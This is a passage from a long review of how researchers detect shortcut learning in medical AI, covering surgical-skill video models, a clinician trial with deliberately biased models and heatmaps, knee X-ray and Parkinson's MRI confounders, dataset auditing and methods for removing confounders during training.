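Explanations can still suggest what to test. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues note in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that developers use explanations to find faults in models. Heatmaps led Fleischmann and colleagues to suspect the knee markers, but the evidence came from the ablation, in which they removed the markers.

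In the low-risk windows of the infant videos, CAM marked both arms but only the right leg, and Grad-CAM marked the right leg and right hip. This asymmetry is worth following up because healthy infants have no obvious reason to show low-risk movement more in one leg. It could come from an imbalance in the data, like the one-sided hip patients in Sadeghsalehi's study, from a camera usually placed on one side, or from chance in training.

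Researchers could mirror every skeleton and run the trained model again. If the predictions change, the model treats the two sides differently. Researchers could then retrain the model once without the right leg and once without the left. If accuracy falls only when the right leg is removed, that leg's data contain something that the left leg's do not. They could then tabulate which side the disease affected in each infant and where the camera stood at each hospital.

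The model's reliance on speed needs a similar follow-up, since an infant may move slowly because of cerebral palsy or because it is sleepy. Adding realistic jitter to the tracks of high-risk infants would show whether a poor camera can lower their predicted risk. Retraining without velocities would show how much accuracy depends on them, although the network could still compute speed from the positions unless the researchers also shuffled the frames. Comparing infants within one hospital would help separate the effects of cerebral palsy from those of local filming conditions, but the test set has only 21 cases, so most of the 13 hospitals would have too few for a useful answer.

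## What experts catch: surgical video and a trial with clinicians

Surgical skill is easier to break into parts than an infant's movement. Someone rating a stitch can point to the seconds when the surgeon fumbled the needle, and researchers can compare these with the seconds a model relied on. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for SAIS, a model that rates surgeons from videos of operations.

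### Marking the seconds that show poor skill

The videos come from robot-assisted operations to remove a cancerous prostate, and show surgeons sewing the bladder to the urethra with about 24 stitches. SAIS rates two parts of each stitch as low or high skill: grasping the needle (needle handling) and pushing it through the tissue (needle driving). Handling counts as low skill if the surgeon grasps the needle three or more times. Driving counts as low skill if the surgeon adjusts the needle four or more times on the way through, or pulls it all the way back out.

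| Site | Videos | Participants | Handling clips | Driving clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California (USC) | 78 | 19 surgeons | 912 | 530 |
| St. Antonius Hospital, Germany | 60 | 18 surgeons | 240 | 280 |
| Houston Methodist Hospital, Texas | 20 | 5 surgeons | 184 | 220 |
| Training laboratory | 69 | 38 medical students | 328 | none |

SAIS was trained only on USC clips. The researchers put all clips from an operation in the same set, but a surgeon could appear in both the training and test sets, so the model could have recognised some surgeons at USC. It could not have done so in Germany, where its AUROC for handling was slightly higher (0.873, against 0.849 at USC).

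Two trained raters, from a team of medical students and surgical residents, then marked the moments in each low-skill clip that justified the rating. They practised until their marks overlapped by more than 80%. Where the two raters still disagreed, the researchers kept only the moments that both had marked, typically about 30% of a clip. The raters knew each clip had a low rating, and they worked from the written criteria.

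### Measuring agreement with the raters

SAIS turns each frame into a list of numbers, combines these lists into one summary of the clip, then uses that summary to rate the surgeon. The attention weights determine how much each frame contributes to the summary. Kiyasseh and colleagues used the weights from the last layer as the model's explanation.

They then chose a threshold and counted every frame above it as highlighted. Precision is the share of highlighted frames that the raters had marked, and recall is the share of marked frames that the model highlighted. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises performance across all thresholds.

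If the raters mark three of ten frames and the model ranks those three first, third and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first marked frame, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The average of these values, 0.81, is a common estimate of AUPRC. A random ranking scores about equal to the share of marked frames, which is roughly 0.30 in this study.

The results for needle handling are below. The last two rows come from models that also trained on the raters' marks.

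| Source of the highlights | USC | St. Antonius | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, ordinary training | 0.488 | 0.629 | 0.551 |
| Attention, trained on marks | 0.595 | 0.687 | 0.617 |
| Direct prediction of the marks | 0.677 | 0.724 | 0.697 |

With ordinary training, the highlights agreed with the raters better than chance but far from perfectly, scoring 0.428 for needle driving at USC. Agreement on handling was unexpectedly better at the two hospitals that supplied no training data. Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest this is because USC had more novices, who work in more varied ways. The measure could also produce such a gap, because guessing would score 0.45 at a hospital where raters mark 45% of the frames, but 0.30 at one where they mark 30%.

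The researchers also compared groups of surgeons by lifetime number of robotic operations, by the size of the patient's prostate and by the severity of the cancer. Prostate size and cancer severity describe the patients, since one surgeon can operate on both large and small glands. At USC, agreement on handling was about 0.54 for glands up to 49 ml and 0.47 for larger ones. In Germany it was 0.63 for both, and in Houston the difference reversed, with 0.58 for smaller glands and 0.63 for larger ones. Only five surgeons operated in Houston, so one or two of them could account for the reversal. In the training laboratory, the highlights were less reliable for male students than for female students.

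### Training on the raters' marks

Kiyasseh and colleagues call their remedy TWIX, for "training with explanations". They added a small module that takes the numbers for each frame and estimates how likely the raters were to mark it. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

total loss = skill loss + importance loss.

The skill loss is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which is small when the summary of a clip is closer to its correct skill class than to the other one. The importance loss is cross-entropy, added up over the frames t:

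importance loss = −Σ [ y(t) × log ŷ(t) + (1 − y(t)) × log(1 − ŷ(t)) ].

Here y(t) is 1 if the raters marked the frame and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(t) is the module's estimate, between 0 and 1. For a marked frame, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.30, so training pushes the estimate up. The paper prints the formula with y(t) and 1 − y(t) swapped, which would reward the module for choosing unmarked frames. This is probably a misprint, since agreement with the raters improved. Only low-skill clips contribute to the importance loss, because the raters marked only those clips.

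For needle handling, TWIX also raised agreement in the lower-scoring groups. When the researchers grouped clips by prostate size, the lower-scoring group rose from about 0.50 to 0.60 at USC, from 0.62 to 0.75 in Germany and from 0.64 to 0.80 in Houston. The paper elsewhere gives the Houston starting score as 0.58, so the size of that gain is uncertain. For needle driving, TWIX barely improved the highlights.

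The highest scores in the table, from direct prediction, are the weakest evidence about how SAIS rates surgeons. The skill rating does not use the prediction module's output, so the model could learn to find the moments the raters marked and still base its rating on something else. The rise in the attention scores is more relevant, because attention determines what goes into the summary. But even perfect agreement with the raters would show only which moments attention weighted most, not which details in them affected the rating. A frame in which the surgeon regrasps the needle also shows blood, tissue and the hospital's instruments, any of which could influence the rating.

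Training on the marks also slightly improved the skill ratings.

| Skill | Hospital | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling | USC | 0.849 | 0.859 |
| Handling | St. Antonius | 0.873 | 0.885 |
| Handling | Houston | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Driving | USC | 0.822 | 0.850 |
| Driving | St. Antonius | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| Driving | Houston | 0.728 | 0.757 |

Most of these gains are no larger than the variation between the ten training runs, though five of the six results moved in the same direction. SAIS may have stopped using a shortcut, as the researchers hoped, or it may simply have learned more from the marks about what poor technique looks like, as models often do when given extra labels.

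### Did SAIS have a shortcut to lose?

Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, tested one possible shortcut, the surgeon's experience. SAIS might score surgeons on the effortless manner of an expert instead of counting grasps. After the researchers adjusted for the number of operations a surgeon had done, SAIS's output still predicted the true rating (odds ratio 2.27), so the output contains information beyond experience. SAIS could still be using experience as well. A more direct check would compare the scores of novices and experts on clips with the same true rating.

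The same paper measured bias by the share of low-skill ratings that were correct. For needle driving at USC, this was about 0.85 for novices and 0.75 for experts. In Houston, it was 0.57 for novices and 0.80 for experts. Such gaps can appear even when the model has the same error rates for both groups. For example, a model might correctly rate 80% of both low-skill and high-skill clips in each group. If 60% of one group's clips are truly low skill, 86% of its low ratings will be correct. If only 40% of the other group's clips are truly low skill, 73% of its low ratings will be correct.

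TWIX raised the lowest of these shares by up to 32% at USC, but its effects elsewhere were smaller and less consistent. Two other strategies reduced wrongly low ratings more than TWIX did but made wrongly high ratings worse.

None of this shows whether training on experts' marks removes a shortcut, because nobody knows whether SAIS had one. Researchers could test this by planting a shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did with X-rays. They could add a faint tint to the low-skill training clips, train the model with and without TWIX, and count how often the tint changes a rating. A tint covers every frame, including the marked ones, so TWIX might well fail this test.

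### Diagnosing patients with a biased model

The raters of surgical video had time, written criteria and no patient to treat. In a randomised trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied clinicians under more ordinary conditions. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part in an online survey. They saw nine cases of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

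Clinicians assessed the first two cases without a model, to measure their own accuracy. The next six cases included a model's score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. In three of the six cases with a model, the researchers had deliberately biased it. Syfrah, a website that reproduces the trial's registration record, lists the three versions of this bias.

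| Biased diagnosis | The model always gave a high score when |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | the patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | the patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses were standard. The trial tested each of the three biases with and without Grad-CAM heatmaps, making six arms. The 226 clinicians in the heatmap arms saw a heatmap over the X-ray whenever a score was above 50, and the 231 in the other arms saw none. The table combines the three biases and shows changes in percentage points from the baseline of 73%.

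| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (about 76%) | +4.4 (about 77%) |
| Biased | −11.3 (about 62%) | −9.1 (about 64%) |

Heatmaps added 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.2 points with the biased one. If clinicians had used them to spot the bias, the gain with the biased model should have been much larger. Without heatmaps, most of the errors caused by the biased model were diagnoses of conditions that the patients did not have, and heatmaps did little to prevent these.

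*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall to argue that explanations can be counterproductive. The trial doesn't support that, because accuracy fell further without explanations. It does show that the heatmaps failed as a safeguard for clinicians.

The heatmaps showed obvious signs of bias. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the pneumonia example comes from a model the team had trained to predict age. Its heatmap highlights bones outside the lungs, since bone density changes with age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the prediction.

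The results do not show why this failed. Clinicians may have ignored the map, taken the highlighted bones for imprecision in the display, or noticed the problem and trusted the score anyway. Asking them after each case whether the highlighted area was relevant would help distinguish these explanations. Asking what they think of the model would be less useful, because clinicians may say they are sceptical of AI advice and still rely on it, a finding that *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites from earlier research.

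### Why the two tasks are hard to compare

Someone who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice a bias like the one for pneumonia. A high score for an 84-year-old with respiratory failure is unremarkable, and the bias becomes obvious only when every patient over 80 gets a high score. A developer with a thousand recordings can see that pattern by plotting the score against age. The clinicians saw the biased model three times, mixed with a standard one, and their job was to diagnose the patient.

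The surgical raters also had an easier task because they only marked the videos and never had to judge the model. A computer made the comparison. Neither study therefore measures how often experts find a shortcut when asked to look for one. The experiment by Adebayo and colleagues comes closer. In it, only people who had both a warning and a suitable tool rejected the faulty model.

Trials with clinicians have become more common since, but few address this question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 23 of them published in 2025. Explanations improved decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured this. Only six studies explicitly measured whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, one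 had mixed results and one found no effect. About two-thirds of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, so the favourable results are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

The larger recent studies also found average gains alongside individual errors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) compared how 76 dermatologists performed when the AI gave predictions alone and when it also gave explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations, but 20 dermatologists did worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When they had been right on their own and the model was wrong, they resisted its advice only 64.6% of the time. That study tested written answers, not heatmaps, but it suggests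 that a correct initial judgement gives clinicians only limited protection against a model's wrong advice.

### Finding a reason for whatever ranks high

A reviewer who sees the model's ranking first may find a plausible reason for almost any feature in it. Someone surprised to see trunk motion in a hand test, for example, may soon explain it as compensation, which may or may not be right. *ExpOS* (Papo, Smoller and Laufer, 2026) describes a model that rates surgical trainees from their hand movements. When trainees closed a layer of tissue called fascia, the model's most important summary feature was the time taken. Most surgeons would accept this because skilled people tend to work faster, but a trainee can also finish quickly by being careless. The researchers did not compare the model's highlights with experts' marks.

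*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns of an "illusion of interpretability", in which clinicians infer a mechanism that isn't there, and suggests that the risk is greatest when a heatmap matches clinical intuition. The concern is reasonable, but the review does not measure how often this happens. A dermatology study described by DHInsights provides some indirect evidence. In that study, plausible-sounding explanations based on unclear skin features could convince people without medical knowledge. Trained clinicians were more resistant when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement, but this leaves open how they respond when a false explanation agrees with it.

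A direct experiment would give clinicians either a model's real feature ranking or a random one, and ask them to explain the top five features. If they justified the random ranking almost as often as the real one, their approval would be very weak evidence that a feature is a real sign. Suppose reviewers find a good reason for 90% of real signs and 70% of shortcuts. For a feature equally likely to be either, approval raises the probability that it is a real sign only from 50% to 56%.

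Many reviews still work in this order. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists looked at scans beside their heatmaps and judged, among other things, whether the model had highlighted irrelevant features. The heatmaps were also compared with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists, and the average overlap was 0.72. The outlines are a firmer standard if they were drawn first, because a reviewer can't adjust them to suit the heatmap.

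### Writing down the expected features first

For a model of filmed movement, a clinician writes a list instead of drawing an outline. Before seeing any ranking, the clinician lists the features that the disease should change during the test and the direction of each change. The list also includes differences between the groups that could mislead a model, such as height, seating or clothing. The table shows the steps of a full review and the evidence for each.

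| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A clinician watches sample videos and writes both lists before seeing the ranking | Untested in the studies above |
| A second clinician does the same separately, and researchers measure their agreement | SAIS raters reached 80% overlap, but with strict criteria and training |
| Researchers compare the lists with the ranking by computer, for each hospital and patient group | Feasible for SAIS, where agreement differed between groups |
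| Clinicians explain the unexpected features, with some unimportant ones mixed in as decoys | Untested |
| Developers test the highly ranked features, expected or not, for example by ablation or matching | Exposed problems in several of the gait studies |
| The hospital does not rely on treating clinicians to catch what remains | Supported by the Michigan trial |

The closest evidence for the first step comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept its advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that such designs reduce over-reliance but make the software less pleasant to use. That drawback matters in a busy ward, but much less in a single review before a model goes into service. However, the research concerns people who accept or reject individual predictions, and reviewing a whole model may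 be different.

A list is useful only if it separates real signs from shortcuts better than approval after the fact does. Suppose it contains 60% of the real signs that the model uses and 10% of the shortcuts. If the model uses equal numbers of each, a feature on the list has an 86% chance of being a real sign. A feature missing from the list still has a 31% chance of being a real sign, so developers should test it before deleting it. Features on the list need testing too, because a thick jacket can change shoulder angle just as ataxia can.

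These percentages are invented, but a trial could replace them with real ones. Researchers would train some models with a planted shortcut and some without, then randomly assign clinicians to write their lists either before or after seeing the ranking. If 30% of one group and 50% of the other caught the shortcut, about 93 clinicians per group would give 80% power to detect the difference. The Michigan trial had more than twice as many participants in total. Some models must have no shortcut, because otherwise a clinician who rejected every model would get a perfect score.

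## Medical images: testing for a confounder by name

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular attribute, such as the patient's age or the scanner, can test for that reliance directly, without a heatmap. Researchers have developed these tests furthest for still medical images, where some collections include thousands of patients and record where each image came from.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

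Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a New Hampshire hospital system, trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used over 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUROC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Other reports describe these figures as accuracies of 73% and 63%, but accuracy is a different measure from AUROC.

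The researchers did not believe that a person's knee shows what they drink. They showed that networks could learn many other things from the same images. ZME Science reports accuracies of 98.7% for the patient's sex, 98.2% for the clinical centre and 92.1% for race. It also calls the beer result an accuracy, though that figure is an AUROC, so these may be AUROCs too. Networks could also identify the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the year of the image. They might recognise the centre from where staff placed the labels, or from the areas staff blacked out to hide patients' details.

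Such cues help to predict diet if diet differs between centres or between groups of patients. Suppose two centres are the same size, and 60% of patients avoid beer at one and 30% at the other. A network that recognised only the centre would predict beer avoidance with an AUROC of about 0.65. In an earlier analysis of the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients' demographics and outcomes differed significantly between centres.

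This explanation is likely but incomplete. The researchers point out that the results show which cues networks can learn, not which ones the beer model used. Body weight may also have contributed, since a knee X-ray shows some of the surrounding soft tissue.

When the team tried to remove the influence of the manufacturer or the centre, the networks found other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls these attempts only marginally successful. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, says a model prevented from learning one cue will learn another it had previously ignored.

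This is unsurprising, because training strengthens a cue only as far as it reduces the remaining errors. If a label in the corner already identifies the centre, a fainter cue such as image contrast corrects few further errors, and the network may barely use it. Once the researchers cover the label, the contrast can correct many errors, and training strengthens it instead. A centre leaves many such traces, because it has its own machines, staff and practices. Removing all of them would still leave cues to the patient's sex and race.

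People were unlikely to mistake the beer result for a discovery. They could easily have made that mistake if the researchers had used the same cues to predict something plausible, such as who would later develop knee pain, with an AUROC of 0.73.

### Probing a Parkinson's classifier for the scanner

Souza, Winder and colleagues, in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, asked whether a model that detects Parkinson's disease from brain scans was secretly recognising the hospital. They had 1,880 MRI scans from 41 centres, 867 of them from people with Parkinson's. Before training, they removed the skull from each scan and aligned the brain to a standard atlas. They then probed the model as follows:

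1. Train a network on 1,478 scans to separate patients from healthy people.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, so that further training cannot change them.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has an output for each possible answer, such as 41 outputs for the 41 centres.
4. Train only the new layer, and test it on the other 402 scans.

The new layer can only add up the frozen values with new weights, so whatever it predicts must already be present in them.

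| Predicted attribute | Possible answers | Accuracy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease (original last layer) | 2 | 74% | 53% by always answering "healthy" |
| Sex | 2 | 75% | 65% by always answering "male" |
| Centre | 41 | 71% | 2% by guessing at random |
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% | 5% by guessing at random |

The comparisons for centre and scanner are lenient, because always naming the most common one would beat random guessing. Even so, the probe identified about 20 of the centres and completely missed only five of the 19 scanners. The result for sex is weaker, because the probe recognised 92% of the men but only 45% of the women.

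A high score also doesn't prove that training on Parkinson's made the network identify the scanner, because even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input. Probing an untrained copy would show how much of the 79% can be reached without training, but the paper reports no such comparison.

Souza and colleagues tried to establish whether the model used these attributes. They did not analyse sex further because Parkinson's was about equally common among the men and women in the data. Its prevalence did vary across centres and scanners, and one source, OASIS, supplied only healthy people. For centre and scanner, they therefore ran a mediation analysis, which splits the association between the patient's true diagnosis and the model's prediction into a part that runs through the centre or scanner the probe predicted and a part that does not.

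The centre mediated about half of the association (an indirect effect of 1.50, against a direct effect of 1.49), and the scanner mediated about a quarter (0.73 against 2.00). The researchers say this supports the idea that scan conditions contribute significantly to the prediction. They also write that the mediation analysis ruled out sex as a confounder, but their results table shows they did not run it for sex.

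A weakness of the mediation result is that the probe could predict the centre better than chance even if the frozen values contained only signs of Parkinson's and no trace of the centre. It could do this by predicting OASIS whenever a brain looked healthy. Its predictions would then follow the disease, and the mediation analysis would attribute to the centre what the model had learned from the brain. Probing patients and healthy people separately would avoid this, because everyone in each group has the same diagnosis and the probe couldn't use it to predict the centre.

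### Varying how much a model encodes

Reading an attribute from a model once cannot show what would happen if the attribute were harder to read. Brown and colleagues tested this by training many versions of each model. Each version had two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age, computed from the same internal values. Training normally adjusts those values to improve both outputs. The researchers multiplied the age output's influence on this adjustment by a chosen factor. A positive factor put more information about age into the shared values, and a negative factor removed it.

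The 25 factors and five repeats gave 125 versions of the model. For each, the researchers measured how accurately a probe could read age and how much the rates of correct and false detections varied with age. If the model uses age as a shortcut, versions that contain less age information should treat young and old patients more equally. The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's error and the variation in detection rates with age, so a negative number suggests a shortcut.

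| Model | Average age gap between people with and without the condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, gap exaggerated | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, ages balanced | about none | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 (not significant) |

The acne model showed several signs of using age as a shortcut. Age was strongly associated with acne in the data, a probe could recover age from the model to within about ten years, and performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But making age harder to recover didn't reliably make the model fairer, so Brown and colleagues concluded that the differences in performance had another cause. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the correlation of −0.18 (p = 0.07) is close to the −0.22 (p = 0.02) that they accepted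 as evidence of a weak shortcut. The evidence from the contrast between the exaggerated and balanced data is much stronger.

### If the same patient had gone to another hospital

A counterfactual test compares a model's prediction with the one it would have made if one attribute had been different and everything else about the patient had stayed the same. To test the effect of the hospital, researchers could in principle scan the same people at two sites. They can't vary a patient's sex this way, so they need a second model to estimate what would have changed.

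One approach is to edit the image and run the classifier again. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2025) instead edited the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer. They trained a generative model to learn how attributes produce those values, then used it to work out what the values would be without a given attribute.

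A simplified example with one value shows the idea. Suppose the generative model has learned that

value = 4 × (signs of disease) + 3 × (scanned at site A) + personal remainder,

where each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not. A patient with signs of disease, scanned at site A, has a value of 7.5. The personal remainder must therefore be 7.5 − 4 − 3 = 0.5. Removing the site while keeping the disease and the remainder gives 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. If the classifier's last layer multiplies this value by 2, the patient's score falls by 6 points, all of which came from the site. Researchers repeat this for every patient and measure the classifier's performance on the edited values.

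The study used MRI scans of 426 people with Parkinson's and 409 healthy people from nine sites. Removing information about the site lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing information about sex changed it by only 0.004. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so site information accounted for more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. This is stronger evidence that the classifier uses site information than a probe can give, because the test measures how much performance the classifier loses without it.

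The result agrees with the one from the 41 centres, where site also appeared to matter and sex did not. However, the researchers named on both papers all belong to one research group, so the agreement is not fully independent.

The result also depends on the quality of the generative model. If one site scans mostly patients, the model must separate the effects of the disease from those of the site. With enough patients and healthy people at every site, researchers can estimate both from the data. At a site with only patients, the estimates depend on assumptions, and a poor assumption would remove signs of disease along with the site's effects. The remaining AUROC of 0.65 could also come from something other than the disease, because the test removed only the attributes that the researchers had named.

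### Auditing the data before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, the dataset tool from Johns Hopkins and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute for utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can recover the attribute from the image, text or measurements.

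Both scores use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If A is the attribute and Y the label,

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the invented study with two filming rooms, half the people are patients, so the uncertainty about a person's diagnosis is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. Among people filmed in room A, 90% are patients, which leaves 0.47 bits, and the same holds for room B with the groups reversed. The utility of the room is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. It would be 0 if the room were unrelated to the diagnosis and 1 if the room always gave it away. (The published scores include an adjustment for chance and for the number of categories.)

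To measure detectability, researchers train a model to predict the attribute from the data, then calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. They use cross-validation so that every prediction is for an example the model was not trained on. If the disease affects the image, they train a separate predictor for each diagnosis, a precaution the Parkinson's probe lacked. Otherwise, a predictor could appear to identify the clinic when it is only detecting tumours, which are more common in photographs from a cancer clinic.

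Drenkow and colleagues audited a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with the label "malignant" or "benign".

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height in pixels | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width in pixels | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

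The top three attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. The researchers think that image size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic. They had resized every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before the audit, but the original size was still easy to recover, presumably because each camera leaves other traces. A model can also detect skin colour fairly well, but skin colour is unrelated to the label in this collection, so it offers no shortcut on its own.

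ICT&health explains how the cameras could mislead a model. The photographs in its example came from two clinics that used different cameras. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers. One clinic regularly placed a ruler beside the skin to track growth. A model could learn to associate a certain camera or a ruler with cancer, and then fail on a photograph from a patient's own smartphone.

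Rulers are not among the seven attributes in the table. An audit can rank only recorded attributes, so unless someone records which photographs contain a ruler, the effect of rulers can appear only indirectly, through the clinic or the camera. Researchers can then use the audit to choose which photographs to compare, but a person still has to look at them.

The team estimated how much damage a utility as small as 0.05 could do. They added an artificial mark that any model could detect and made it agree with the diagnosis about as often as the real attributes did. They trained a model on the marked images, then tested it on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The AUROC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark kept its usual relationship to the diagnosis. This is close to a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect than the mark and their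 relationship to the diagnosis rarely reverses completely.

The same audit can flag missing values, which people don't usually think of as attributes. In a table of 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were of this kind, such as the absence of a temperature reading. Pose data also have gaps where the software fails to track a joint, and a researcher could audit those the same way.

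A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut, because a real sign of disease also predicts the label and is visible in the image. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave the final judgement to clinicians. The audit also scores attributes one at a time, so it could miss two that predict the label only in combination.

### Removing a confounder during training

Once researchers know the confounder, they can try to train a model that doesn't use it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, by Müller and Berens, compares several ways to do this. In its main medical example, the model had to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and the confounder was the patient's sex. The researchers selected training images so that 95% showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. They tested each model on images with no association between sex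 and fluid, and on images with the association reversed, where a model that relies on sex should do badly.

The simplest remedy is rebalancing, which shows the model the rare combinations (women with fluid and men without it) more often, so that they count as much in training as the common ones.

Adversarial training gives the model a second output that tries to predict sex, and rewards the shared internal values for making it fail:

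loss = error in detecting fluid − λ × error in predicting sex.

The number λ sets how strongly the second part counts.

The remaining methods split the internal values into two halves, z₁ for fluid and z₂ for sex, and penalise any dependence D between them:

loss = average error on both tasks + λ × D(z₁, z₂).

The three methods differ in how they measure D. Distance correlation measures, across every pair of images, whether those far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. It is zero only if the halves are independent. The second method trains an extra network to estimate the mutual information between the halves. The third, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the distribution of values in z₁ with that in z₂.

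The table gives the results for the chest X-rays. The fourth column shows how often a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the half meant for fluid or, for adversarial training, from the single set of values. The ideal is 50%.

| Method | AUROC, no association | AUROC, association reversed | Sex still readable | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
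| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 23 |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |
| Mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 1 |

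With ordinary training, the model did slightly worse than guessing when the association reversed. Rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the lost performance, and on these X-rays the more elaborate methods were no better within the margin of error. On eye scans with an artificial pattern as the confounder, combining rebalancing with distance correlation worked better than rebalancing alone. The AUROC on the reversed set rose from 0.74 to 0.90 with rebalancing and to 0.98 with both, and the results varied much less between training runs.

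Distance correlation hardly helped the X-ray model without rebalancing, probably because the penalty conflicts with the task. When 95% of people with fluid are men, even perfect measurements of fluid and sex depend strongly on each other, so the penalty is high even for a correct model. Rebalancing removes the conflict. The mutual-information method did well without rebalancing but trained slowly. On a third dataset, of handwritten digits, it took 501 minutes, compared with one minute for ordinary training and three for distance correlation with rebalancing.

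Mean discrepancy performed worst of the three penalties. Müller and Berens suggest this is because it is sensitive to how the values are distributed. A more basic reason may be that it checks whether the two halves have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If z₁ and z₂ were identical, they would be completely dependent, yet the penalty would be close to zero.

The fourth column gives another example of information that a model contains but hardly uses. After rebalancing, a classifier could still correctly predict sex from the fluid half 67% of the time, yet the model performed almost as well as models from which information about sex had nearly disappeared.

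These gains came from tests with a very strong association. When the researchers varied its strength, they saw little benefit on the digits until the association exceeded 85%, although some methods helped the chest X-ray model from about 70%. The benchmark also tested one known confounder at a time. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another shortcut once training has suppressed the first, as the knee networks did.

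### What these tests would need for height in video

All of these tests also work for models that take video or keypoints instead of still images. Researchers can probe the internal values of such a network, and they can audit a collection of clips as they would a collection of photographs. The main requirement is a record of each participant's height.

| Test | What researchers need besides the videos | What would point to height |
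|---|---|---|
| Probe | Recorded heights, and more people than a small study has | Nothing by itself; it shows only that height is readable |
| Varying the encoding | Recorded heights, and time to train dozens of models | Errors depend less on height as height becomes harder to read |
| Counterfactual | Recorded heights, with tall and short people in both diagnostic groups | Scores or AUROC change when height does |
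| Audit | Recorded heights and diagnoses | High utility and high detectability |
| Removal during training | Recorded heights, and some people with the rare combinations | Performance improves on people who break the pattern |

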